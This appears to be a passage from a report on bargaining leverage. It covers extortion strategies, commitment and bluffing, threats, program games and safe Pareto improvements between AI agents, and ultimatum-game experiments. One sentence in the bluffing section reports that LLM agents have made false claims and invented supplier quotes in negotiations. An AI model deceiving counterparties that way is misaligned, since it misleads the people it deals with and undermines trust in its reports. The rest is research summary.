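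In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can demand much more than a tit-for-tat player does. They found rules that depend only on the last round yet fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does. An *extortion strategy* is a rule of this kind that keeps the player's gains at a fixed multiple of the opponent's.

The table sets out one rule for an extortioner that aims to gain three times as much as its opponent, under the usual payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player's gain is its payoff minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

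| What happened in the last round | Extortioner's gain | Opponent's gain | Extortioner's gain minus three times the opponent's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. If the extortioner has just cooperated, its chance of cooperating again is 1 plus the number in the second-to-last column divided by 26. If it has just defected, its chance of cooperating is that fraction alone. The fraction is therefore the expected change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a player can start cooperating only about as often as it stops. The numbers in the second-to-last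 column must therefore also average zero, which means that the extortioner's average gain is exactly three times the opponent's.

An opponent that always cooperates against this rule gets about 1.91 a round, while the extortioner defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and gets about 3.73. The opponent cannot do better, since it would get 1 by always defecting and something in between by mixing the two. An opponent that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own payoff will therefore end up cooperating fully, and each gain it makes raises the extortioner's payoff by three times as much.

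The two players' payoffs are symmetric, so the extortioner has no better alternatives and nothing more to offer. If the opponent refused to cooperate, it would lose about 0.91 a round and the extortioner would lose about 2.73. This gives the opponent ample leverage, but using it would be pointless if the extortioner never changes its rule. The shares are unequal because one side adapts and the other does not. Whether people or LLM agents actually give in must be tested experimentally, although *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that such programs did control the scores of human opponents.

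Extortioners do badly against each other. If each holds its gain at three times the other's, both gains must be zero, so each gets 1, while two ordinary cooperators would each get 3. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that a successful strategy spreads and so meets itself more often, which keeps extortion from lasting. In evolutionary simulations in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), a related family of generous rules, which forgive defection, came to dominate all but the smallest populations.

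There are two known exceptions. Extortion has much better prospects when the players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living in it, because extortioners then never face their own kind. It can also be stable if extortioners recognise one another and treat only outsiders harshly, according to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012). Both conditions could plausibly hold in a market where one firm's agents do all the selling and another's do all the buying.

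### Unequal partners in a model and an experiment

Hauser and colleagues state that direct reciprocity requires leverage, and tested what happens when players have unequal leverage. In their game, each player receives an *endowment*, a fixed income in every round, and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply each contribution by the contributor's *productivity* and divide the result equally among the players. With two players and productivities between 1 and 2, a player gets back less than it puts in from its own contribution, but the pair together gets more.

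Write e for an endowment and r for a productivity. If player i contributes everything, it loses (1 − rᵢ/2)eᵢ, and it receives rⱼeⱼ/2 when player j does the same. Full cooperation is then possible only if δ is at least

(2 − rᵢ)eᵢ/(rⱼeⱼ)

for both players. A rich player has a lot to lose by contributing and little to fear from a poor partner's withdrawal. If one player has nearly everything, no discount factor is high enough. When the two are equally productive, an equal division of income makes cooperation easiest. When they are not, the more productive player should have more. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation needs the least patience if the more productive player gets about 69 of every 100 units of income, because both players' thresholds then equal about 0.17.

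Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online and put them in anonymous pairs to play five versions of the game, for at least 20 rounds. For each version, the table gives the discount factor required by the stricter of the two players' conditions, first under grim and then under win-stay lose-shift, followed by what people did. The surplus is the pair's earnings minus its income.

| Endowments | Productivities | Needed under grim | Needed under win-stay lose-shift | Share of income contributed | Surplus |
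|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | impossible | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | impossible | impossible | 45.5% | 23.1% |

People contributed over 70% of their income in all three versions of the game where forgiving reciprocity could work, and less than half in the other two. This match is limited evidence, because the first 20 rounds were certain and each further round had a 50% chance of happening, so no single discount factor describes the game. But a simple dislike of inequality does not easily explain the pattern, since the version in which one player was both richer and more productive produced the largest surplus.

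In the last row, the rich player would get 72.5 a round if both players contributed everything and 75 if neither contributed, so the poor player could not make full cooperation worthwhile for the rich one by threatening to withhold its contribution. Poor players still matched or exceeded their partner's last contribution, as a share of income, in 85.9% of rounds, compared with 44.9% for rich players.

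Cooperation shrank there but did not vanish. In 12.4% of rounds, both players contributed 25 tokens, which was all the poor player had and a third of what the rich player had. This left the poor player with 40 and the rich player with 90, each 15 more than without cooperation, so some pairs had evidently found a smaller deal that suited both.

The poor players in this version earned an average of 43.5 tokens a round from an income of 25, and the rich players earned 79.5 from an income of 75. The weaker party got most of the surplus because the rules divided the pot equally and allowed no side payments, though bargaining theory may seem to predict the opposite. A rich player who disliked these terms could only contribute less, so weakness affected how much the players cooperated more than it affected who gained more.

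### Conventions between groups

Agents in a large population often deal with strangers, so they may rely on what they have learned about a stranger's group. Philosophers have modelled this with the Nash demand game. As O'Connor explains in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, two players each demand a share of a resource, and they get what they asked for if the demands are compatible. Otherwise both receive a low disagreement payoff.

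When members of a single population learn from experience, they usually all end up demanding half. If the population contains two recognisable groups, two further conventions become possible, in which one group always demands more and the other always accepts less. Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor studied how power affects this process in 2017. In their model, which LaCroix and O'Connor (2022) describe in *Power by Association*, every member of one group has a higher disagreement payoff, which makes that group more likely to end up with the larger share.

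Suppose agents bargain in pairs over a resource of 10, and each can demand 4, 5 or 6. An agent remembers that its last four opponents demanded 5, 6, 6 and 6, and it chooses whichever demand would have earned the most against them. If it gets nothing from a disagreement, demanding 4 would have earned 16 in total and demanding 5 only 5, so it gives in. If it gets 4 from each disagreement, demanding 5 would have earned 17, so it holds out. Its opponents then meet higher demands, remember them, and begin to give in, without anyone having to issue a threat.

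LaCroix and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings and found that even one powerful member, in a population of ten, made its whole group more likely to get the larger share. The opponents could not tell the powerful member from the rest, so they learned to concede to all of them. In one variant, the agents met at random for 100 rounds and then settled with permanent partners. When powerful members received a payoff of 4.5 from disagreement, about 90% of them came to demand the larger share, as did 31% of the ordinary members of their group, roughly twice as many as when nobody was powerful.

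Those ordinary members had no real leverage, but they benefited from perceived leverage because their opponents generalised from one partner to another. When agents paired off permanently at the start, only the powerful members gained. When agents kept a separate memory of each partner, the ordinary members' advantage shrank but did not disappear, because their opponents still relied on general experience with each new partner. Conversely, an agent with a good disagreement payoff in these models can receive the smaller share because its group does.

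Bargaining outcomes can depend on how fast each side learns as well as on power. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) explains that evolutionary theorists call it a *Red King effect* when the group that adapts more slowly does better. Bruner likewise found that groups that adapt faster often settle for worse divisions. This resembles extortion, because the side that adjusts first adjusts to the other's demands.

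All these results come from simulations with a few possible demands and very simple learners. They show how a convention could disadvantage a weak group, but they are not evidence that any particular inequality arose this way.

### Choosing another partner

So far the Client could punish a cheating Provider only by cheating back. If the Client can also leave, the Provider may lose much more. If the Provider's payoffs remain T = 10, R = 9 and P = 8.9, and it earns 5 in any round without a partner, then even a careless Client is worth much more to it than none.

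If the Client leaves after being cheated and the Provider needs one round to find a replacement, the Provider gains 1 now and loses 4 in the next round. It will then keep its word if its discount factor is at least 0.25, compared with about 0.91 when the Client could only stay and retaliate. If other Clients hear of the cheating and all refuse to deal with the Provider, the threshold falls to 0.2. The Client has more leverage because it can now leave, even though its contribution is no more valuable than before.

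This leverage disappears if the Provider can immediately replace the Client with one who doesn't know its record. The Provider could then cheat a new partner in every round and get 10 each time. Partner choice protects weak parties when they are scarce or when others learn who has cheated. Where Clients outnumber Providers, as in the market where one extra Client ruined the terms for all Clients, a Client that leaves may hurt only itself.

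A Client also needs a better partner to leave for. An opponent who gets 1.91 a round from an extortioner could spend one round alone, earning nothing, and then get 3 a round from an ordinary cooperator. Leaving is the better choice if its discount factor is above about 0.64, and the extortioner then has nobody to extort. But if every Provider follows the convention of demanding 6 out of 10, a Client gets 4 wherever it goes. A Provider has a reason to ask for only 5 if it would otherwise have no partner. The simulations by LaCroix and O'Connor excluded this incentive because they assigned partners at random.

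## Private information, commitments and threats

In LaCroix and O'Connor's simulations, ordinary members of a group gained because their opponents could not tell them from the powerful members and so overestimated their leverage. A negotiator can cause the same mistake on purpose by bluffing. It can also create real leverage by binding itself in advance to refuse anything less than it demands. Either method can win one party better terms, but both can prevent deals that would have benefited everyone.

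### Hidden reservation values

Suppose the Client wants to buy computing time from the Provider. The Provider's cost and the value to the Client are each equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1, and each side knows only its own amount. Ideally they would trade whenever the value exceeds the cost.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can ensure that a buyer and seller trade whenever the good is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, and only then, if both take part voluntarily, each acts in its own interest and no outsider subsidises them. The theorem applies when the cost and the value are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, so that nobody can be sure in advance that a mutually beneficial deal exists.

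Each side can gain by misstating its cost or value. One procedure removes this incentive. When the two trade, the Client pays the Provider's cost and the Provider receives the Client's value, so neither can improve its own price by lying. With a cost of 0.3 and a value of 0.8, each side gains 0.5. The trade creates only 0.5 in total, so an outsider has to supply the other 0.5. This subsidy would average 1/6 per negotiation, equal to the average gain from trade. An entry fee could not fund it, because a Provider with a cost near 1 expects almost no gain and would stay away. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show that every fully efficient procedure has the same shortfall.

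In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed a simple procedure that needs no subsidy. Each side submits a sealed price. If the Client's bid is at least the Provider's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise they do not trade. In one equilibrium, a Provider with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and a Client with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12.

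A slightly higher bid wins the Client a few more trades, but it raises the price, by half the increase, in every trade the Client would have made anyway. To balance these effects, a Client with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.62. A Provider with a cost of 0.3 asks for 0.45, and they trade at about 0.53. If the Client's value were 0.5, it would bid about 0.42 and they would not trade, although a trade would have given them a combined gain of 0.2.

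The two formulas imply that the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. They therefore complete 9/16 of the deals that would benefit both. The deals they miss are the least valuable, so they still realise about 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can realise a larger share with these values.

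Even this result requires the parties to follow the rules when they would rather not. Ausubel and colleagues point out that, with probability 7/32, the sealed prices reveal a gain that is positive but less than 1/4, and both sides must walk away from a deal they know would benefit them. If they expected to reopen the talks, they would have a reason to bid differently.

The theorem does not apply if everybody knows that a mutually beneficial deal exists. If the seller's cost never exceeds 0.4 and the buyer's value is never below 0.6, both gain by trading at a fixed price of 0.5. Competition also reduces the loss. With m buyers and m sellers in one market, the amount by which traders misstate their values shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, and the lost gains from trade shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m². Ten times as many traders on each side would cut the loss by a factor of about 100.

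Private information about quality can do much more damage. Suppose a seller values its product at some amount between 0 and 1, depending on quality, with all amounts equally likely, and any buyer would value it at 1.5 times that amount. At a price of 0.6, only sellers with values up to 0.6 would sell, so the average product would be worth 0.45 to the buyer, which is less than the price. The same problem arises at every price, and no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure leads to any trade.

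### Bluffing about outside options

When the Provider and the Client divide 100, both know that a deal is possible, but either can mislead the other about its own alternatives. Under the outside option principle, a Provider gets 70 if it has a rival offer of 70, and 50 if it has no rival offer. In a single deal, a Provider with no rival offer can also get 70 if it convinces the Client that it has one of 70.

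If the Client matches the claimed offer, it keeps 30. If it insists on an even split, a Provider that is bluffing will accept and the Client keeps 50, but a Provider with a real offer will leave and the Client gets nothing. Matching is the better choice if at least 40% of such claims are true, so bluffing works only when enough other parties are honest.

If a Provider loses nothing when a bluff fails, every Provider without an offer will claim to have one. The table shows the outcomes when 20% or 60% of Providers really have an offer of 70. Providers with the offer get 70 in every case.

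| Providers with a real offer | Client's average if it cannot check | Bluffer's payoff | Client's average if it can check | Payoff of a Provider without an offer if the Client can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| 60% | 30 | 70 | 38 | 50 |

When 60% of Providers have a real offer, the Client believes everyone who claims to have one, and each bluffer takes 20 from the Client. When 20% have one, the Client believes no one, so bluffers gain nothing, but every Provider with a real offer leaves. Each departure wastes 30, and the Client bears all of that loss.

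Free and reliable checks remove the gain from bluffing. Providers with a real offer will show it, and the others' silence will reveal that they have none. Occasional checks can also deter bluffing if there is a penalty for being caught. If the Client catches half of all bluffs, a bluff that would gain 20 if undetected loses on average once the penalty exceeds 20.

Verification is less useful when evidence is easy to forge. For example, a friendly firm might issue an offer it would never honour. Some sources of leverage, such as patience or the worst price a party would accept, also leave no document to inspect. LLM agents have bluffed by making false claims in negotiations and inventing quotes from suppliers. Software might still be open to closer inspection than a firm's managers are. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton study commitments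 under which an agent reveals private information only on certain conditions.

### Tying one's own hands

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to concede. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying. If the seller learns of the bet in time, he must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet has lowered the buyer's reservation value, so he can prove his limit instead of bluffing about it.

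The Provider could do the same by depositing 70 with a third party, which keeps the deposit if the Provider accepts less than 70 of the 100. Even an offer of 69 would then be worse for the Provider than no deal, so a Client that has made no commitment will settle for 30. Schelling noted that a negotiator can get a similar advantage by sending a representative whose instructions are hard to change.

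The Client can use the same method. If both commit to 70, their demands add up to 140 and both get nothing. The table gives the Provider's payoff first.

| | Client stays flexible | Client commits to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Provider commits to 70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

Each side does better by committing if it thinks the other is less than 40% likely to commit. If both put that chance at 30%, both commit and lose everything, even though each made the best choice given its beliefs.

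Seeing the other side's commitment first would prevent an agent from making an incompatible one, but the information can arrive too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, each may do so before learning that the other has done the same.

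### Imitating a stubborn bargainer

A party may benefit from seeming committed even if it is not. In a 2000 model by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, each side has a small chance of being a stubborn type that never accepts less than a fixed demand. An ordinary bargainer can imitate this type and wait for the other side to concede.

Suppose first that only the Provider might be stubborn, and that a stubborn Provider demands 70. The Client cannot sensibly wait forever, so there is a latest date at which it would concede. An ordinary Provider would not give in just before that date, so the Client gains nothing by holding out until then and might as well concede sooner. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date. When the parties can exchange offers very quickly, the Client concedes almost at once, and an ordinary Provider gets about 70 by imitating a stubborn one.

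If both sides might be stubborn and both demand 70, they enter a waiting contest. In this example, each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn and a discount rate of 10% a week.

1. A party that concedes now gets 30. Waiting another week costs it about 3.
2. If the other side concedes, the party gets 70 instead of 30, a gain of 40. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the other side concedes with a probability of about 3/40, or 7.5%, a week.
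3. In equilibrium both ordinary parties concede at this rate. The longer one of them holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. After about 61 weeks, any ordinary party has conceded.

An ordinary party expects only 30 from this contest, because waiting is worth no more to it than conceding immediately. Delay therefore destroys most of what each party hoped to gain by imitation.

A small difference in reputation changes the result. If the Provider has a 4% chance of being stubborn and the Client still has a 1% chance, the Client concedes at the start with 75% probability. An ordinary Provider then averages 60, while an ordinary Client still gets 30.

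These figures assume that 70 is the only demand a stubborn type might make. Abreu and Gul also allowed for many possible demands. In that version, as the chance of stubbornness becomes very small on both sides, the delay disappears and the division approaches Rubinstein's, in which the more patient party gets more.

### Threats and refusals to trade

A party that refuses to trade withholds a benefit, which leaves the other side as well off as if the two had never met. A threat, in the narrower sense, is a conditional promise to make the other side worse off than that. A Provider that will not share its machines for less than 60 is refusing to trade, but it is making a threat if it says it will wreck the Client's existing business unless the Client pays. Both count as leverage if they are credible.

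Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which is why Muthoo's corrupt policeman gained nothing from his power to have the thief punished. If he could bind himself to report any thief who kept more than a small amount, he could take nearly the whole million. Better ways to make binding commitments can therefore make harmful threats more profitable.

It is sometimes unclear whether an action is a threat. Suppose the Client has built its business around machines it has rented from the Provider for years. The Provider may describe cutting the Client off as a refusal to trade, while the Client sees it as a threat. One useful test is whether the Provider would still cut the Client off if doing so could not influence the Client's decisions.

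The argument for ignoring threats is that they are worth making only if the target might give in. Suppose the Client's business is worth 40, the Provider demands 20 for leaving it alone, and wrecking it would cost the Provider 5. If the Provider always carries out a refused threat, making one pays only if the Client gives in more than 20% of the time. A Provider that cares only about its own payoff therefore has no reason to make such a threat against a Client it knows will never give in.

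This policy of ignoring threats works only if the Provider learns of it, and believes it, before making its own commitment. If the Provider has already bound itself, a Client that refuses to pay loses 40 to save 20. The Provider might also carry out one costly threat to frighten other Clients. Or it might commit to disregarding any such policy, which puts the two sides in the same position as two parties that have both committed to 70. A Client that mistakes ordinary hard bargaining for a threat will lose useful deals.

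The Center on Long-Term Risk considers another approach, called a *surrogate goal*. The Client appoints an agent that cares about preserving a worthless file, for example, and gives in to threats against the file as often as the Client would have given in to threats against its business. A Provider that finds the file at least as easy to attack can threaten it instead and extract as many concessions as before. If the Provider carries out the threat, the Client's business survives.

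### Commitments that depend on another agent's code

Software agents might be able to inspect one another's commitments directly. In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's code before choosing an action. In 1984 the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

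Two copies of this program can sustain cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 50. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 20. Cooperation doesn't depend on the threat of punishment in later rounds, because each program responds to the other's code before either acts. The rule is fragile because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their code differs by one character.

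Agents that can read each other's code can still disagree over how to divide the gains from cooperation. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. The first slot gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

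Each side might expect the other to submit a program that demands its own side's favourite slot but gives way to an unconditional demand. The best response to such a program is an unconditional demand. If both sides reason this way, each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot and nobody meets.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves nobody worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. For example, two countries could hold a lottery for territory instead of fighting over it, with each country's chance of winning the same as it would have been in a war.

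DiGiovanni and colleagues asked when agents would each choose such a change for their own benefit. Their method has five steps.

1. Each agent starts with a default program that bargains as the agent would have done anyway, and puts it inside a renegotiation program.
2. The renegotiation program checks whether the other side has submitted one too. If not, it follows its default.
3. If both have, the programs work out what their defaults would do against each other.
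4. If the defaults would produce a result that both sides could improve on, each program names a set of alternatives that it would accept. Every alternative must be at least as good for both as the default result, and each program can adjust its set to how the other chooses its own.
5. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. If they do not, the default result stands.

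Under the paper's assumptions, each agent gets at least its payoff from its least preferred efficient outcome. In the scheduling example this payoff is 1, so both agents do at least as well as in the third slot. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates the guarantee with two countries that can divide territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each 50. The worst efficient split for either country gives it nothing, so both get at least 0 instead of −50.

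Each country can safely offer this fallback. It matters only when bargaining would otherwise end worse, and it gives the other country no more than surrender would, so it does not encourage that country to demand more. A fallback of 50 each would be riskier, because the other country could demand all 100 knowing it would still get 50 if the demands clashed.

The guarantee prevents destruction but does not ensure a profitable deal. If the Provider and the Client both commit to demanding 70 of the 100, each gets 0, which is what it would get from the efficient split that is worst for it. The guarantee then adds nothing, and the 100 can still be lost. The guarantee also does not improve a weak party's terms, since the agents can keep making the same demands.

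The proof requires agents to know one another's payoffs, read one another's code exactly and commit at the same time. It also assumes that each agent maximises its expected payoff and, if two programs have the same expected payoff, chooses the one that accepts more outcomes. Agents must also be certain that others will not punish them for being willing to renegotiate. But they do not have to predict the other side's demands correctly, which makes the result more useful than one that assumes an equilibrium.

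One remaining problem is that an agent with certain beliefs would not agree to any fallback better than the guaranteed minimum. Another, identified in the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, is that the 2024 algorithm offers the fallback to every agent that uses the same kind of program, even one that renegotiates more aggressively, so aggression carries little risk. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this second problem, but the Center has not yet confirmed it formally.

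Another difficulty resembles the way insurance can make people less careful. An agent that expects conflict to do it little harm may make higher demands from the start. The other side may therefore insist on proof that those demands do not depend on whether it takes part. Such proof could be hard to supply because it requires evidence of what an agent would have done in different circumstances.

### Why agents may not reach an equilibrium

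In June 2026 the Center published DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a broader model that divides bargaining between AI agents into two phases. In the first, agents can make full or partial commitments, improve their ability to commit, and open or close the channels through which they learn about each other. The second begins when each knows which program the other has chosen. The agents then state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. Unlike the 2024 paper, this model lets agents commit at different times and does not assume that they maximise expected utility.

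An agent might close a channel so that the other side has no reason to commit early. If the Provider knows that the Client will not see its demand for 70, the Provider cannot use that demand to make the Client concede. But the Provider may close its own channel for the same reason, and both may then commit to incompatible demands.

DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* uses this problem to question whether agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. An agent could try to reach one by inspecting the other side's program before choosing its own. However, the Provider's program might demand more from any Client that looked first, on the theory that such a Client is probably willing to adapt. The Client might then prefer to commit without looking and accept the risk of conflict.

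A Client that promises to lower its demand only if the two demands clash faces the same problem, because the Provider can demand more from a program that contains that promise. A well-designed renegotiation program avoids this by offering a fallback only if the other side demands no more than it would have demanded from the default program.

One objection is that capable agents will learn to predict one another. DiGiovanni replies that past behaviour may come from lower-stakes situations, and that agents revise their strategies as they learn about others. Two agents can also use the same theory of rational choice but disagree about what kind of situation they face.

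DiGiovanni does not claim that such failures are inevitable or estimate how common they would be. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that no agent has private information. Because it includes only two agents at a time, it leaves out reputation. In a market with many agents, a Provider that penalised Clients for inspecting its program might lose business to one that did not.

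## Experiments with people in strong and weak positions

Experimenters have studied how people use leverage since 1982, when Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first ultimatum game. People respond to leverage, usually in the direction theory predicts. But they also give money to strangers who cannot reject a smaller offer, and they turn down money that a purely self-interested person would take.

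### What a veto is worth

Recipients can refuse an offer in an ultimatum game but not a gift in a dictator game, so the difference between the two amounts roughly measures the value of being able to refuse.

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average, and recipients refused 16.2% of the offers. In 2011 Christoph Engel combined 616 versions of the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, and found that dictators gave about 28%. More than a third of them gave nothing, and about one in six gave half. On these figures, the power to refuse adds about 12 percentage points to the share offered to the recipient, and people would give about 70% of a typical ultimatum offer without it.

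However, the two sets of experiments differ in more than the veto. Some of Engel's dictators were giving to charities or to people in need, which raises the average. Robert Forsythe and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 1994 by running both games with the same kind of students and the same sums of $5 or $10. Proposers offered a little under half of the money and dictators gave a little under a quarter, so the veto accounted for about half of the offer. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both games, lists only three studies that made this comparison across countries.

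Dictators' gifts also depend heavily on the circumstances. Giving fell by about half when Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues kept even the experimenter from knowing who had given what. It rose to 52% when Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators identify their recipients and learn something about them. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Engel's analysis held up when Zhang and Ortmann rechecked it, with one important exception. They found that it matters whether the dictator can also take money from the recipient. When the economist John List added that option, far fewer dictators gave anything. Apparently, some dictators in the standard game had given because giving nothing was the meanest choice available.

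Recipients' refusals are easier to interpret. In the impunity game, a variant of the ultimatum game, a recipient who refuses loses the offer but the proposer keeps its share. According to the review *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, people refuse unfair offers least often in this variant and most often in the ordinary game. They refuse more when a refusal hurts the proposer, even if they will never meet the proposer again. Because they will give up money to retaliate, their threat to refuse is credible. The review also found that people who see their position as weak accept more unfair offers, so a recipient who underestimates its leverage may not use it.

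### A little power and none at all

The ultimatum game and the dictator game are the ends of a scale, and experimenters can also test points in between. *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* (Suleiman, 1996) introduced a number δ between 0 and 1, the fraction of the proposed payoffs that the players keep after a refusal. With δ = 0 this is the ultimatum game, and with δ = 1 a refusal changes nothing, as in the dictator game. The table shows how much each side loses if the recipient refuses an offer of 20 out of 100.

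| δ | Cost to the recipient | Cost to the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suleiman found that changing δ systematically changed what both sides did and what they expected of each other. Standard theory predicts no such change, because a recipient who cares only about money accepts 20 at every value of δ below 1.

Michel Handgraaf and colleagues also used a modified ultimatum game in *Less power or powerless?* (2008). Proposers offered less as the balance of power shifted towards them. But offers rose again when the recipient had no power at all, so recipients with a little power did worse than those with none.

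The proposed explanation is that proposers feel responsible for a powerless recipient but see a recipient with some power as an opponent. The researchers' statistical analysis linked the higher offers to this change in how proposers saw the situation, but it is weaker evidence that one causes the other. Another plausible explanation is that a recipient who could have refused has in some sense agreed to the division and so shares the blame for it, while a dictator bears all the blame.

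On either explanation, taking away the last of the recipient's power removes the proposer's fear of a refusal but adds another reason to be generous. The difference between ultimatum and dictator offers would then understate that fear. If the result also applied to a Client whose data slowly go out of date, the Client would get the worst terms shortly before the data became worthless and better terms afterwards, provided the Provider could feel responsible for the Client. But the finding comes from one team's version of one game and needs replication before anyone relies on it in another setting.

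Recipients did not foresee the effect. They preferred more power to less, especially when the alternative was no power at all, and expected more power to bring them more money. A real party might likewise keep a little leverage even when it was doing the party harm. That caution might still be reasonable, given how quickly a dictator's generosity disappears in other versions of the game.

*Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* (Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing, 2014) tried to separate generosity from fear of refusal. Pairs of students in Zürich divided a tedious job of 300 simple additions, which grew to 600 if the responder refused the proposed division. The experiment varied who would do most of the extra work. In the version with a weak responder, a proposer might offer to do 30 additions and leave 270 to the responder. Refusing would raise the proposer's load to 270 and the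 responder's to 330. In the version with a weak proposer, refusing always left the responder with less work.

Ninety-eight pairs finished. Offers and acceptance rates changed with the balance of power, and proposers more often made the offers that were best for themselves when the responder was weak. But the amounts participants donated to the Red Cross did not change. The strong players seem to have been about as kind as the weak ones, and to have asked for more because they could get it. The experiment had no condition in which the responder was entirely powerless, so it did not test Handgraaf's result.

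Weak parties may also try to appear stronger than they are. In the two experiments in *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining* (2011), more recipients deceived the proposer to get a better offer when they had little power, mainly because they worried about a low offer. Proposers with little power raised their offers instead of deceiving more often.

### Alternatives, delay and large imbalances

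In an experiment that Binmore, Shaked and Sutton published in 1989, pairs bargained over £7 by alternating offers, and the money shrank by a tenth with each refusal. One player could leave and collect a fixed sum of £0, £2 or £4, depending on the condition. Ignoring the small advantage of moving first, the outside option principle predicts that this player will get £3.50 in the first two conditions and £4 in the third. If the outside option served as the disagreement point, the player would get £4.50 with an option of £2 and £5.50 with an option of £4. The agreements came closer to the principle's predictions, so people largely ignored a threat to leave for £2.

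Other experiments support the direction of the principle's predictions more than the exact amounts. According to the review of earlier work in Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Eythan Weg and colleagues found in 1996 that outside options moved people's demands in the direction theory predicted, but not to the predicted levels.

Patience affects people's bargaining much less than Rubinstein's model implies. In 1989, Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth tested bargaining games with different numbers of rounds and different discount factors, and the results did not closely match the equilibrium for players who care only about money. Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, repeated the test with three ways of making delay costly. The number of rounds made no difference, and they found only mixed evidence that the discount factor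 mattered. People respond more clearly to outside options, perhaps because a sum they can collect by leaving is easy to understand, while the effect of patience has to be worked out over several rounds.

People sometimes fail to reach a deal even when there is a surplus to share, although bargaining theory predicts one however unequal the parties are. Nicholas and Rai, in *Are Efficient Bargaining Power Disparities Unfair?*, changed the ultimatum game so that the proposer receives a fixed sum after a refusal, while the responder still gets nothing. If the fixed sum is 80 and the total to be divided is 100, refusing an offer of 10 costs each side 10, whereas in the ordinary game it would cost the proposer 90. For several sizes of the fixed sum, proposers stated an offer and responders stated the minimum they would accept.

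Nicholas and Rai call an imbalance unfair if the average offer is lower than the average minimum that responders would accept and selfish proposers offer less than other proposers. By this test, small imbalances were fair and sufficiently large ones were unfair. The large ones were also inefficient, under a definition that treats money the proposer takes after a refusal as an imperfect substitute for money divided by consent. An average offer below the average minimum implies that many pairs would fail to agree, so a very strong party may lose deals by pressing its advantage against people who would rather have nothing than accept a low offer.

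### Conditional cooperation, punishment and extortion

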